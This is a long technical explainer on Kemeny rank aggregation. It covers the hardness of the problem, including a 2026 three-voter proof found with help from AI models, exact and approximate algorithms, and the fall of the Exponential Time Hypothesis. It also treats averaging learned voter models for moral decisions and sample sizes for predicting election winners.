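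Finding a Kemeny ranking is easy with one or two voters, because any voter's own ranking is one. Dwork and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard with four voters, which was relevant to their application, where a few search engines rank many pages. Adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings leaves all the margins unchanged, so hardness for four voters implies hardness for six, eight and so on. For odd numbers, Georg Bachmeier and colleagues proved hardness for seven in 2019. Three and five remained open until July 2026, when Peters settled both by proving hardness for three.

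Peters's proof starts from MAX CUT, an NP-hard problem about dividing the points of a network into two camps so that as many links as possible run between the camps. It turns the network into an election as follows:

1. Each point becomes six blocks of alternatives, labelled A to F. Majorities favour earlier letters over later ones, except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C.
2. Only two orders of the six blocks override as few as three of the fifteen majorities between them: ABCDEF and DAEBFC. The first stands for putting the point in the left camp and the second for putting it in the right camp.
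3. Each link becomes two more alternatives. One adds an extra cost unless the link has an end in the left camp, and the other adds the same cost unless it has an end in the right camp. A link avoids both only by running between the camps.
4. Every link between the camps therefore lowers the total by the same amount, and the cheapest ranking reveals the largest possible number of such links.

Three voters are enough to create these majorities. The orders AEFBCD, BDFACE and CDEABF of the blocks produce all fifteen, each by two votes to one.

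An AI model found the proof. Peters had been asking language models about the five-voter case for some time with little success. He then gave OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra two earlier papers and a warning about an approach he considered a dead end. After working on its own for about 6 hours and 45 minutes, it produced a complicated proof for five voters. The same model and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped Peters simplify that proof over many rounds. Claude Fable 5 then made little progress on the three-voter case but produced notes and scripts. Given these and the five-voter proof, GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found a proof for three voters in roughly four hours. Peters's own mathematical contribution was mainly to simplify it, and he wrote the paper himself because he finds current models very bad at explaining their thinking. He and Claude models also formalized the proof in Lean, a language in which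 a computer checks every step.

Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proves the same result independently; the manuscript was essentially complete when Peters's paper appeared. Both proofs start from MAX CUT but use different constructions. Madarasi goes further by showing that, even with three voters, checking whether a given ranking is optimal is co-NP-complete.

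The other result describes how much agreement removes the difficulty. If more than two thirds of the voters support the majority side of every pair, cycles are impossible and sorting by majority gives the Kemeny ranking. This is because a voter with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle of three, so the average support for those majorities can't exceed two thirds. Madarasi proves that if the guaranteed support is two thirds or less, the problem is NP-complete for any fixed number of voters that is three or more. In the 23-voter example, the strongest majority has 15 votes, or 65%, which is below the two-thirds threshold.

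Finding only the winner is no easier than finding the ranking. Deciding whether a given alternative is a Kemeny winner is complete for the class Θ₂ᵖ, which contains the problems that a computer could solve quickly if it could submit one batch of NP questions and receive all the answers at once. Madarasi shows that this holds even with three voters, which Peters had only thought likely. The winner problems for Carroll's and H. P. Young's rules are also complete for Θ₂ᵖ. Carroll's rule, published under his real name, Charles Dodgson, elects the alternative that needs the fewest swaps of neighbours in voters' lists to become a Condorcet winner. Young's rule elects the one that needs the fewest voters to drop out. In the 23-voter example, both rules elect B, which needs one swap under Carroll's rule and two departures under Young's.

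### Exact answers in practice

NP-hardness describes how the work grows for the hardest inputs, and the inputs in these proofs are enormous. Peters's construction turns even a triangle, with three points and three links, into an election with about 14 billion alternatives. The proof is therefore not evidence that the Kemeny ranking is hard to compute for twenty alternatives.

Dynamic programming can always find an exact Kemeny ranking of twenty alternatives. It works because the best order for the alternatives in the top few places, meaning the one that overrides the smallest total margin, doesn't depend on how the rest are arranged below them. A computer can therefore find the best order of every set of alternatives, starting with the small sets. For each set, it tries every member in last place and adds the margins this overrides to the stored total for the set without that member.

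With the 23 voters, each pair can follow its majority without penalty, which gives AB, BC and CA. For the full set, putting A last adds a penalty of 1, because A beats B, while putting B last adds 3 and putting C last adds 7. A therefore goes after the stored order BC, giving BCA. For twenty alternatives, an ordinary computer can easily handle the 2^20 subsets, or about a million, and the roughly ten million choices of a last member, compared with 2.4 × 10^18 complete rankings. Each additional alternative doubles the number of subsets, so thirty alternatives have about a billion and forty have about a trillion, which is too many to store in an ordinary computer's memory.

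Larger problems often have structure that shortens the search. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026), which also covers rankings with imposed conditions, gives tests that settle the order of two alternatives in every Kemeny ranking. In a simple version, X must stand above Y if its margin over Y is larger than the sum of the margins by which other alternatives beat X. If X stood below Y, moving it to just above Y would lower the cost. This test solves the 23-voter example without any search. C beats A by 7 and loses only to B, by 3, so C must stand above A. B beats C by 3 and loses only to A, by 1, so B must stand above C.

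Integer programming is another exact approach. It uses a variable for each ordered pair of alternatives, equal to 1 if the first ranks above the second and 0 otherwise. For every possible cycle of three alternatives, a constraint prevents the solution from placing A above B, B above C, and C above A. Twenty alternatives need 2,280 such constraints. General-purpose software then searches for the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with people's rankings, typically ruling out large groups of rankings at once.

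Ali and Meila (2011), in *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*, compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms. Their data included 37 web searches, each with about 315 results ranked by four search engines, and the placings of 59 skiers in 16 race runs. The difficulty depended on how much the rankings agreed, which they classed as strong consensus, weak consensus or no consensus. In the regime they considered most interesting, integer programming did well, as did two approximate methods. These were local search, which keeps moving single alternatives to better positions, and a shortened version of branch and bound, which builds rankings from the top and abandons unpromising beginnings. With strong agreement, full branch and bound examines only about as many partial rankings as there are pairs of alternatives, though in the worst case it examines a factorial number. If the input rankings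 split evenly on nearly every pair, all possible rankings have almost the same total disagreement with them, so finding the exact optimum gains little.

Karpinski and Schudy (2010), in *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation*, proved a bound on the time needed to compute the Kemeny ranking that falls as voters agree more. They write OPT for the average distance between the Kemeny ranking and the voters' rankings, which is 30/23, or about 1.3, in the example. The number of steps their algorithm takes grows like 2 raised to a constant times √OPT, plus a polynomial in the number of alternatives. The best earlier bound had OPT itself in the exponent. The algorithm starts from the Borda order, calculates how far each alternative's position in the Kemeny ranking can be from its Borda position, and runs the dynamic programme only on rankings within those limits.

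The algorithm's constants limit its use on small problems. If the Borda order of twenty alternatives has an average distance of 10 from the votes, the windows extend nearly 18 places in each direction and exclude almost nothing. The algorithm's advantage is also limited when voters disagree about a fixed share of all pairs. OPT then grows with the square of the number of alternatives, so its square root grows in proportion to that number, as does the exponent in the ordinary dynamic programme's running time.

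### Approximate rankings and their winners

When exact methods are too slow, several fast ones guarantee a total distance within a fixed factor of the minimum. Dwork and colleagues achieve a factor of 2 by choosing the ranking with the smallest total footrule distance. The footrule distance adds up how many places each alternative moves between two rankings, and it is always between one and two times the Kendall tau distance. The chosen ranking's Kendall tau total is therefore at most its footrule total, which is no larger than the Kemeny ranking's footrule total, which is at most twice the Kemeny minimum. The ranking is easy to find because, as with Borda's squared distances, each alternative's position adds to the total independently of the others. For the 23 voters, the method returns BCA, the exact answer.

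Phung and Hamel list an approximation factor of 4 for the Copeland order and 5 for the Borda order, which sorts alternatives by the total share of voters who prefer other alternatives to them. In 2007, Claire Mathieu and Warren Schudy published a polynomial-time approximation scheme. For any chosen tolerance, such as 1%, it gives a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within that tolerance of the optimum, but the running time rises so steeply as the tolerance shrinks that the scheme is of little practical use.

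These guarantees can be very weak. In the example, the worst of the six rankings, ACB, has 39 disagreements, 1.3 times the minimum of 30, so a method with a guaranteed factor of 2 could return any ranking. ACB puts A first, although C beats A by 15 to 8. The factor of 1.3 understates how much worse ACB is, because most of the 39 disagreements are unavoidable. If we count only overridden margins, ACB is ten times as bad as BCA.

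The problem remains when there are more alternatives. With twenty alternatives, moving the winner from first place to last changes the order of 19 of the 190 pairs. If the winner's majorities over the others are narrow, this barely affects the total distance, but an AI system that acts only on the first-placed option will choose a different one. Of the established approximate methods that Phung and Hamel compare, only Copeland always ranks a Condorcet winner first.

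Dwork and colleagues describe a fast way to improve a ranking, called local Kemenization. It swaps adjacent alternatives whenever a majority prefers the lower one, and each swap reduces the total distance. Once no such swap remains, any Condorcet winner must be first, because it would beat any alternative directly above it. If there is no Condorcet winner, the rankings that need no more swaps can have different winners, as ABC, BCA and CAB do for the 23 voters. A developer who needs the Kemeny winner, and not just a ranking that is close to the votes, has to find an exact solution or prove that every ranking with another winner has a greater total distance.

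### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can solve an NP-hard problem, but NP-hardness alone doesn't establish how slow the best method must be. For more precise lower bounds, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether yes-or-no values for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. Under the hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero.

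The hypothesis is false. OpenAI released a refutation on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both come with Lean proofs. In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent is proportional to n × log log n / √(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n. Lance Fortnow stresses in the Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that this is nowhere near solving all NP problems in subexponential time. The refutation also doesn't show that the statements derived from the hypothesis are false. Kemeny's rule is still NP-hard, because that result never depended on the hypothesis.

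A lower bound by Karpinski and Schudy did depend on the hypothesis. They argued that the √OPT in their algorithm's exponent could not be substantially improved for the general feedback arc set problem on weighted tournaments. Their proof translates Vertex Cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link has at least one chosen endpoint, into this problem. A network with n points becomes a tournament with 2n alternatives and an OPT of at most about n². An algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √OPT would therefore solve Vertex Cover with an exponent that grows more slowly than n, which the hypothesis ruled out. Such algorithms for Vertex Cover now exist, as *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes, so the argument no longer establishes the lower bound.

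 *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* also explains why the new algorithms do not carry over to every problem, which matters for rankings.

The new algorithms help only if a problem can be written as a 3-SAT formula with few variables. Conditions on a whole solution, such as the requirement that it be connected, tend to need about n log n variables, which cancels the gain. Rankings have the same difficulty, since distinguishing the m! rankings of m alternatives takes roughly m log m yes-or-no variables. With that many variables, the new bound has an exponent larger than m, which is worse than the dynamic programme over subsets. *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) likewise places problems that require the absence of cycles among those the refutation is not known to cover.

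Weaker lower bounds may still hold. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with an exponent of n^(1 − ε), for any constant ε above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis. If it holds, the paper's general theorem, applied to Karpinski and Schudy's translation, rules out an exponent of OPT^(1/2 − ε), so √OPT can be improved only slightly.

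A lower bound that lost its support when the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell can also turn out to be false, as happened with Cluster Editing. This problem asks for the fewest links to add or remove so that a network splits into separate, fully connected groups. Yixin Cao and Jianer Chen had conjectured that it has a subexponential algorithm of the kind known for feedback arc set in tournaments, but the hypothesis seemed to rule this out. After the hypothesis fell, *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gave such an algorithm. The algorithm needed a new translation into 3-SAT because the existing ones produced formulas that were too large.

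None of this changes how long it takes to rank twenty or fifty alternatives today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm just tries all the possibilities on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could come close to storing an input that large.

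## Learning a model of each voter and averaging the models

The methods described so far start from rankings that people have submitted. A self-driving car whose brakes have failed faces a choice that nobody has ranked, because that mix of passengers and pedestrians may never have occurred. Its designers can instead use people's answers to other dilemmas to learn a model of how each person judges such choices, predict everyone's ranking of the options at hand, and combine the predictions. The system that Noothigattu and colleagues built from the Moral Machine data also learns a model of each voter, but it averages these models in advance into a single summary model, which is used in place of the individual models when the car has to decide.

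### Random utility models

A random utility model adds noise to each alternative's score and ranks the alternatives by the results. Suppose x's score exceeds z's by d. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which adds normal noise with variance 1/2 to each score, x ranks above z with probability Φ(d), the area under the standard normal curve to the left of d. In the Plackett–Luce model, which adds Gumbel noise with scale 1, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). When d is 1, the probability is 84% under Thurstone–Mosteller and 73% under Plackett–Luce.

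Noothigattu and colleagues compute the scores from features so that the model covers alternatives nobody has seen. Each alternative is a list of numbers, each voter has a weight for every feature, and the score is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Take a voter with a weight of 1.5 for each person saved and 0.5 for each dog. Saving two people and one dog scores 3.5, while saving one person and three dogs scores 3. The model predicts that this voter chooses the two people and the dog with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%. Adding a third option to the dilemma doesn't change how often the model ranks one of these two above the other.

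### Four steps from comparisons to a decision

The system works as follows:

1. Collect comparisons. Visitors to the Moral Machine website judged 13 dilemmas per session, each with two outcomes. Twenty-two features describe the group at risk in an outcome: whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of 20 character types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. The total number of characters is a 23rd feature. The data contain 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 each.
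2. Fit a weight vector, which is the list of a person's weights for all the features, to each voter's answers. The best vector is the one that makes the voter's actual answers most probable. The function to maximize is concave, so a standard search can't get stuck on a false peak.
3. Average the 1.3 million vectors, feature by feature.
4. When a dilemma arises, score the available outcomes with the average vector and choose the highest. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this only for cases where every technical way out has failed and the law doesn't settle the choice.

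Ideally, the summary model would reproduce the average of all the voters' predicted profiles. No simple formula achieves this, so Noothigattu and colleagues match scores instead of rankings. They prove that, for every alternative, the average vector gives the noisy score whose distribution is closest to that of the voters' averaged noisy scores. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

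The noise means different things in steps 2 and 4. In one voter's model, 69% represents uncertainty about what that voter would choose, while in the summary model it represents the share of the population that prefers one outcome to another. Yet the amount of noise is the same in both, no matter how much the voters disagree.

### Why the rules agree on the summary model

Suppose we apply the system to the 23 voters, and each voter's model gives a score of 2 to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. The average scores are the Borda totals divided by 23, which are 0.87 for A, 1.04 for B and 1.09 for C, so the system chooses C. The next table compares the pairwise shares in the summary model with those among the real voters.

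| | Real voters | Summary model |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | 65% | 59% |
| B over A | 48% | 57% |
| C over B | 43% | 52% |

Two of the three majorities have reversed, and the cycle has disappeared. On the real votes, plurality elects B, elimination voting elects A and Borda elects C. On votes drawn from the summary model, all three rules elect C.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this agreement is general, using a relation they call swap-dominance. An alternative x swap-dominates y if every ranking that puts x above y is at least as common as the same ranking with x and y exchanged. This condition is much stronger than winning a majority. C beats A by 15 votes to 8 but does not swap-dominate it, because only two voters rank CBA while four rank ABC. None of the three alternatives swap-dominates another in the real profile.

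The theorem covers every rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic. A rule is monotonic if moving a winner up in some voters' rankings never makes it lose and never turns a loser into a winner. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

1. Under the summary model, x swap-dominates y whenever x has the higher score. Take any two noisy scores u and v, with u the larger, and let x's score exceed y's by d. With normal noise, it is e^(2(u − v)d) times as likely that x gets u and y gets v as the other way round. This holds whatever scores the other alternatives get, so every ranking with x above y is at least as probable as its exchanged twin.
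2. Now suppose that a rule elects y but not x. Some rankings with x above y have more voters than their twins. In these surplus votes, raise y to just below x, and then lower x to y's old place. Because the rule is monotonic, x still loses.
3. Exchanging x and y in all the surplus votes produces the original profile with the names of x and y swapped. The rule elected y before, so a neutral rule must now elect x, which contradicts the previous step.
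4. A rule that rejects x must therefore also reject everything that x swap-dominates. The alternative with the highest score swap-dominates all the others, so a rule that rejected it would have no winner left.

Plurality, Borda, Copeland and maximin meet the conditions. Elimination voting isn't monotonic, since raising the winner in some rankings can change which rival is eliminated first. It still elects the alternative with the highest score, because swap-dominance gives that alternative the most first places in every round. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) find in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* that many well-known rules choose the same alternative under a weaker condition, that the majorities in the model never form a cycle.

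Borda also becomes more consistent. If two equally large camps have the rankings XUVYW and YWXUV, Borda elects X from all five alternatives, but Y when only W, X and Y are available. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this can't happen under the summary model with either Borda or Copeland, so the winner from a large set also wins in any smaller set that still includes it.

Because of the theorem, the car can apply any of these rules by calculating one score per alternative and picking the highest. It never has to build a profile, which would have |A|! entries for a set A of alternatives.

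Fioravanti and colleagues suggest that a designer could justify the system's decisions by citing the good properties of all the voting rules that support those decisions. But the rules produce the same result only because averaging has removed the disagreement among voters that the rules resolve differently. In the 23-voter example, the fact that every rule selects C from the averaged model is no evidence that C is the right choice, since the same rules select three different winners from the actual votes.

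### How closely the average matched a vote

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the fitting step on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. They fitted weights to the voters' simulated answers and compared the resulting Borda winner with the Borda winner under the true weights. The table shows how often the two matched.

| Setting | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
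| 20 voters, 5 alternatives, 10 features | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| The same with 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| The same with 3 alternatives | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| The same with 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

The test of the averaging step used the fitted models of the Moral Machine voters. The benchmark repeatedly drew a random voter and a ranking from that voter's model, then applied Borda to those rankings. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same winner as the benchmark 98.2% of the time with two alternatives and 95.1% of the time with ten. Some of the mismatches may come from sampling error in the benchmark.

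These high figures show that averaging the fitted models lost little, but not that the models were accurate, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on the test dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that about 14 comparisons per voter may be too few. The simulation with 20 features suggests the same, since even 30 comparisons gave the right winner only three times in four. Noothigattu and colleagues also report that later work, which assumed that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, predicted people's answers better.

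With 23 weights and 14 answers, some vector will usually agree with every answer. Doubling that vector makes the answers even more probable, so no finite vector fits best. A developer therefore has to penalize large weights or stop the search at some point. This choice affects the length of each voter's vector, and so how much that voter counts in the average.

Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, which shares two authors with the original paper, that averaging was needed because a system with 1.3 million voters can't consult each voter's model in a split second. The factorial size of the profile was not the reason, since even the test with ten alternatives sampled rankings without listing all 3,628,800. Speed is less of an obstacle when there are only two outcomes, because an exact count then needs one value of Φ per voter, and a modern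 processor can calculate 1.3 million of them in well under a second.

### A majority that loses to the average

Averaging can give the wrong result even when there is only one feature. Suppose x has one unit more of it than z, 60% of voters give the feature a weight of 2, and the other 40% give it a weight of −4. The average weight is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−4) = −0.4, so the system picks z even though 60% of voters prefer x.

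If the election instead uses rankings sampled from each voter's model, x wins. A voter with a weight of 2 prefers x with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%, and a voter with a weight of −4 almost never does. The share of sampled rankings that favour x is therefore 0.6 × 97.7%, or about 58.6%. Under the summary model, this share is Φ(−0.4), or 34%. With only two alternatives, plurality, Borda and all the other rules discussed here follow the majority, so they would all elect x.

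The weights come from choices between pairs, and a larger weight means only that the voter's choices are more predictable. Someone who would be mildly annoyed by x but always picks z gets a larger weight than someone who agonizes over each case and sometimes changes sides. So the weights can't justify z on the grounds that the minority cares twice as much. Averaging them as if they were amounts of satisfaction also requires comparing satisfaction between people, which Arrow rejected.

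The data also barely determine the difference that the result depends on. If a voter with a weight of 2 makes 14 comparisons like the one between x and z, there is a 72% chance that all 14 answers favour x. A voter with a weight of 4 would almost certainly give the same 14 answers. The fitting procedure then can't distinguish the two voters, even though one should count twice as much in the average.

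As a partial remedy, Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarizing the voters with a mixture of several models instead of one. Two models would represent this population exactly, but the swap-dominance theorem would no longer apply, so the designer would again have to choose a voting rule.

### Minorities and misreporting

Giving every voter's vector the same length stops predictable voters from counting more, but averaging still treats minorities badly. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a population of two groups, where everyone in a group has the same vector. They assumed that the difference between two alternatives is equally likely to point in any direction. Two vectors at an angle θ then order a random pair of alternatives the same way with probability 1 − θ/180°, so groups at right angles disagree on half of all pairs.

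When the groups disagree, the average sides with the minority in a fraction of cases equal to the angle between the average and the majority's vector, divided by the angle between the two groups. For a minority of 30%, this gives the following results:

| Angle between the groups | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 30° | 29.6% |
| 90° | 25.8% |
| 150° | 12.5% |
| 170° | 4.3% |

The minority always wins less than 30% of disputes, and its share falls as the disagreement grows. When the two groups' vectors point in nearly opposite directions, most of the minority's vector cancels against part of the majority's, so the average points in almost the same direction as the majority's vector. The same average decides every future case, so the minority can't expect to do better in later disputes.

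Misreporting makes this worse. Suppose the minority reports a vector at right angles to the one the majority wants, to pull the average towards its side. The majority can cancel this by tilting its report 25.4° the other way, because 0.7 × sin 25.4° = 0.3. The average then points exactly in the majority's preferred direction, and the majority wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that this happens in every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, a pair of reports that neither group could gain by changing alone. For a 30% minority, an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups' preferred directions is below 154.6°.

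These results assume that people know the size of each group and what the average will be. Visitors to a website with hypothetical dilemmas had little reason to work this out, but organizations competing for real resources might. Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes the incentive to misreport in this two-group setting, but the majority then wins every dispute even if everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues find that letting a randomly drawn voter decide gives the minority its proportional share and gives nobody a reason to lie, but it leaves the outcome to chance.

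### Averaging angles instead of weights

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single fixed vector but chooses it differently. Its angular mean is the direction that minimizes the sum of squared angles to the voters' vectors, with each vector weighted by the number of voters who hold it. With two groups, the angular mean divides the angle between their vectors in proportion to the groups' sizes, so a 30% minority wins 30% of disputes at every angle in the table.

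With more groups, the guarantee covers all pairs of alternatives, disputed or not. If a share α of voters have the same vector, then on average over many decisions, the angular mean orders at least a share α of pairs as those voters would. Baharav and colleagues prove this for items whose features are spread evenly in all directions. The ordinary average has no such guarantee, since a minority directly opposed to the majority can disagree with every decision.

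The angular mean can achieve this in a strange way. Suppose there are two features, and the two groups care only about the first, in opposite directions. With a 30% minority, the angular mean gives the first feature a weight of 0.59 and the second a weight of either 0.81 or −0.81. The minority wins its share of disputes because the irrelevant second feature often decides them, much as a coin toss would.

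Baharav and colleagues also tested the rules on real preference data. Among 137 Moral Machine voters, the average angle between two voters' vectors was only 21°, and the ordinary and angular means were 0.03° apart. If the other voters were as similar, that would help explain why averaging did so well in the original test. To create more disagreement, Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features that spread the voters furthest apart. The next table shows the worst-off voter's agreement with the result, as a multiple of that voter's proportional share. In the Borda column, each voter's model ranks the items and Borda combines the rankings.

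| Data with two features | Ordinary average | Angular mean | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine, 137 voters | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Kidney allocation, 404 voters | 0.3 | 3.3 | 11 |
| Food donations, 19 voters | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

A proportional share is a low standard when every voter counts as a separate group. With 137 voters, each voter's share is less than 1% of the pairs, so even 4.5 times that share means agreement on only about 3% of them.

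### Letting each model vote

Another approach, virtual democracy, skips the averaging. Whenever a decision comes up, each voter's model ranks the available alternatives, and a voting rule combines these predicted rankings. In the example with one feature, x would win, because a voter with a weight of −4 counts no more than one with a weight of 2.

The choice of voting rule matters again, and one consideration is how well each rule works when predictions are wrong. Kahng and colleagues use the same error model that justified Kemeny's rule, in which each additional pairwise disagreement with the true ranking makes a ranking less probable by a constant factor, but here every voter has their own true ranking and the errors come from the learning algorithm. They prove that Borda is robust to these errors. If one alternative's true Borda score is far enough above another's, the probability that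 the predicted votes reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. The guarantee doesn't cover close results, such as C's one-point lead over B among the 23 voters.

Rules that follow the pairwise majorities whenever these form no cycle, such as Copeland, ranked pairs and Kemeny, have no such guarantee. Suppose there are ten alternatives, and 60% of voters rank X first and Y second, while 40% rank Y first and X last. A majority then prefers X to Y. Neighbours in a ranking are the easiest to confuse, so suppose also that the models reverse the top two alternatives 20% of the time but never reverse X and Y when they are nine places apart. X is then ahead of Y in only 0.6 × 80% = 48% of the predicted rankings, so Y wins, and adding more voters makes this mistake more certain.

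Borda puts Y ahead on both the true votes (an average of 8.4 points to 5.4) and the predicted votes (8.4 to 5.3). The prediction errors don't change its result, but this doesn't show that Y should win. Someone who thinks the 60% majority for X should decide will consider Borda wrong on both sets of votes.

Kahng and colleagues developed this theory for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes on surplus food from shops and canteens. Its dispatchers had to find recipients for over 100 donations on a busy day, and 20% of the recipient organizations were getting 70% of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how the people involved built an algorithm to recommend recipients.

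The project began with 23 participants from the staff, recipient organizations, volunteer drivers and donors, of whom 15 completed all the individual sessions. Each participant first answered 40 to 50 comparisons between two possible recipients, which differed in travel time, poverty rate, when they last received a donation and similar factors. The researchers fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model to each participant's answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule by giving points to each factor. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their models. When the 15 participants were shown both versions, ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule.

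The fitted models correctly predicted an average of 83% of each person's answers to 50 new comparisons, ranging from 56% to 94% across the 14 people tested. The handwritten rules averaged 78%. Kahng and colleagues assumed an accuracy of about 90%, which looks slightly optimistic for this group.

All but one of the participants wanted influence to depend on people's roles. Averaging their proposals gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each of the three staff members has about 15 votes out of 100, so the system isn't anonymous. For each donation, every model ranks all the possible recipients, the Borda count combines the rankings, and a human dispatcher chooses from the top twelve.

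This takes about five seconds even with hundreds of possible recipients, because Borda only requires sorting each voter's scores and adding up the points. In a test on past donations, Lee and colleagues found that the algorithm was better than the human dispatchers at directing food to needier recipients, without sending it farther. The people who eat the food had no models of their own, and staff of the recipient organizations represented their interests.

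Voting by models doesn't guarantee minorities a proportional share either. When Baharav and colleagues simulated two groups with nearly opposite preferences, Borda became almost as one-sided as the ordinary average. Proportional Sequential Borda is one remedy. It fills a ranking from the top and, after each choice, reduces each voter's weight in proportion to their contribution to that choice. In a ranking of twelve recipients, which contains 66 pairs, a 30% minority is guaranteed its preferred order in at least 19 pairs. But when there are only two options, such as a car swerving or staying on course, there is just one pair, and the guarantee rounds down to zero.

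## Estimating the result from a random sample of voters or rankings

A food charity with 15 participants can let every participant's model vote on every decision. With millions of voters, a designer can draw a random sample, as pollsters do, and apply the voting rule to the sampled voters' rankings to estimate what the whole population would choose. Because the sample is random, the designer can use probability theory to bound how often the estimate will be wrong.

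### How many rankings are enough

Suppose we want to know what share of a population prefers A to B. We draw ℓ voters independently and record a 1 for each one who prefers A and a 0 for each one who doesn't. The average of these numbers is the share in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, which Dey, Kar and Sanyal (2022), in *Sampling-Based Winner Prediction in District-Based Elections*, use among their tools, applies to any quantity that lies between 0 and 1 for every voter. The probability that the sample average misses the population average by θ or more is at most

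2e^(−2θ²ℓ)

A voting rule usually needs several averages. If we estimate K of them from the same sample, the probability that at least one misses by θ is at most K times as large. Setting this equal to δ, the risk of error we are willing to accept, and solving for ℓ gives

ℓ = ln(2K/δ) / (2θ²)

For the Borda rule with ten alternatives, K is 10, and dividing each voter's points by 9 puts them between 0 and 1. Estimating all ten average scores to within 0.02 with 95% confidence takes ln(400)/0.0008, or about 7,490 rankings. Estimating all 45 pairwise shares to the same precision takes about 9,370. With twenty alternatives there are 190 pairs, but estimating all their shares takes only about 11,170 rankings, because the sample size grows with the logarithm of K. Changing θ has a much larger effect, since halving it from 0.02 to 0.01 quadruples the sample.

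The formula doesn't depend on population size, so 9,370 rankings are enough for a city or a continent. The calculation allows the same person to be drawn twice, which polls normally avoid. Kehne (2026), in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, points out that a sample without repeats can always be used to simulate one with repeats, so it never needs to be larger. Hoeffding's inequality also overstates the risk. With 9,370 rankings, the chance that any of the 45 shares is off by 0.02 or more is at most about 0.5%, compared with the 5% the inequality gives.

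### Margin of victory

Knowing every score to within 0.02 identifies the winner only if the winner leads by more than 0.04. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2018), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, measure how close an election is by its margin of victory, the smallest number of votes that must change to alter the winner. This number depends on the voting rule as well as the votes. Their winner-determination problem is to find the winner with probability at least 1 − δ when the margin of victory among n voters is at least εn. Their method applies the rule to a random sample of complete rankings. The table gives the sample sizes they prove sufficient, omitting constant factors.

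| Rule | Sufficient sample size |
|---|---|
| Plurality | log(1/δ)/ε² |
| Borda, maximin | log(m/δ)/ε² |
| Copeland | log³(m/δ)/ε² |
| Elimination voting | m²(m + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Any homogeneous rule | m!² log(m!/δ)/ε² |

Every rule in the table needs a sample that grows with 1/ε², because with two alternatives they all reduce to majority voting. Finding the majority is then like working out whether a coin lands heads slightly more or slightly less than half the time.

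For plurality, Dey and colleagues give a sample size of 3 ln(2/δ)/ε². If the margin of victory is 10% of the votes (ε = 0.1), 1,107 voters are enough for 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), however many alternatives there are. Extra alternatives add little risk because first-place shares add up to 100%, so most of them are small, and estimates of small shares vary little between samples. With 1,107 voters, the estimate is typically off by 1.5 percentage points for an alternative with half the first places, and by 0.3 points for one with 1% of them.

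Under Borda, every alternative can have a middling score, so the number of voters to sample depends on the number of alternatives. If a voter prefers the winner to some rival, changing that vote to put the rival first and the winner last cuts the winner's lead over the rival by at least m − 1 points, the value of a first place. Bhattacharyya and Dey conclude that a margin of victory of εn implies a lead of at least ε/2 in the average scores, again scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Estimating each score to within ε/4 is therefore enough to identify the winner. When ε is 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of 4,794 voters for ten alternatives and 8,478 for a thousand.

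For Borda and for every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, the required sample size must grow with the logarithm of m, the number of alternatives. Bhattacharyya and Dey prove this with populations in which all rankings are almost equally common, except that one alternative appears in the top half slightly more often than the others. The more alternatives there are, the more likely it is that one of the others beats it in the sample by luck.

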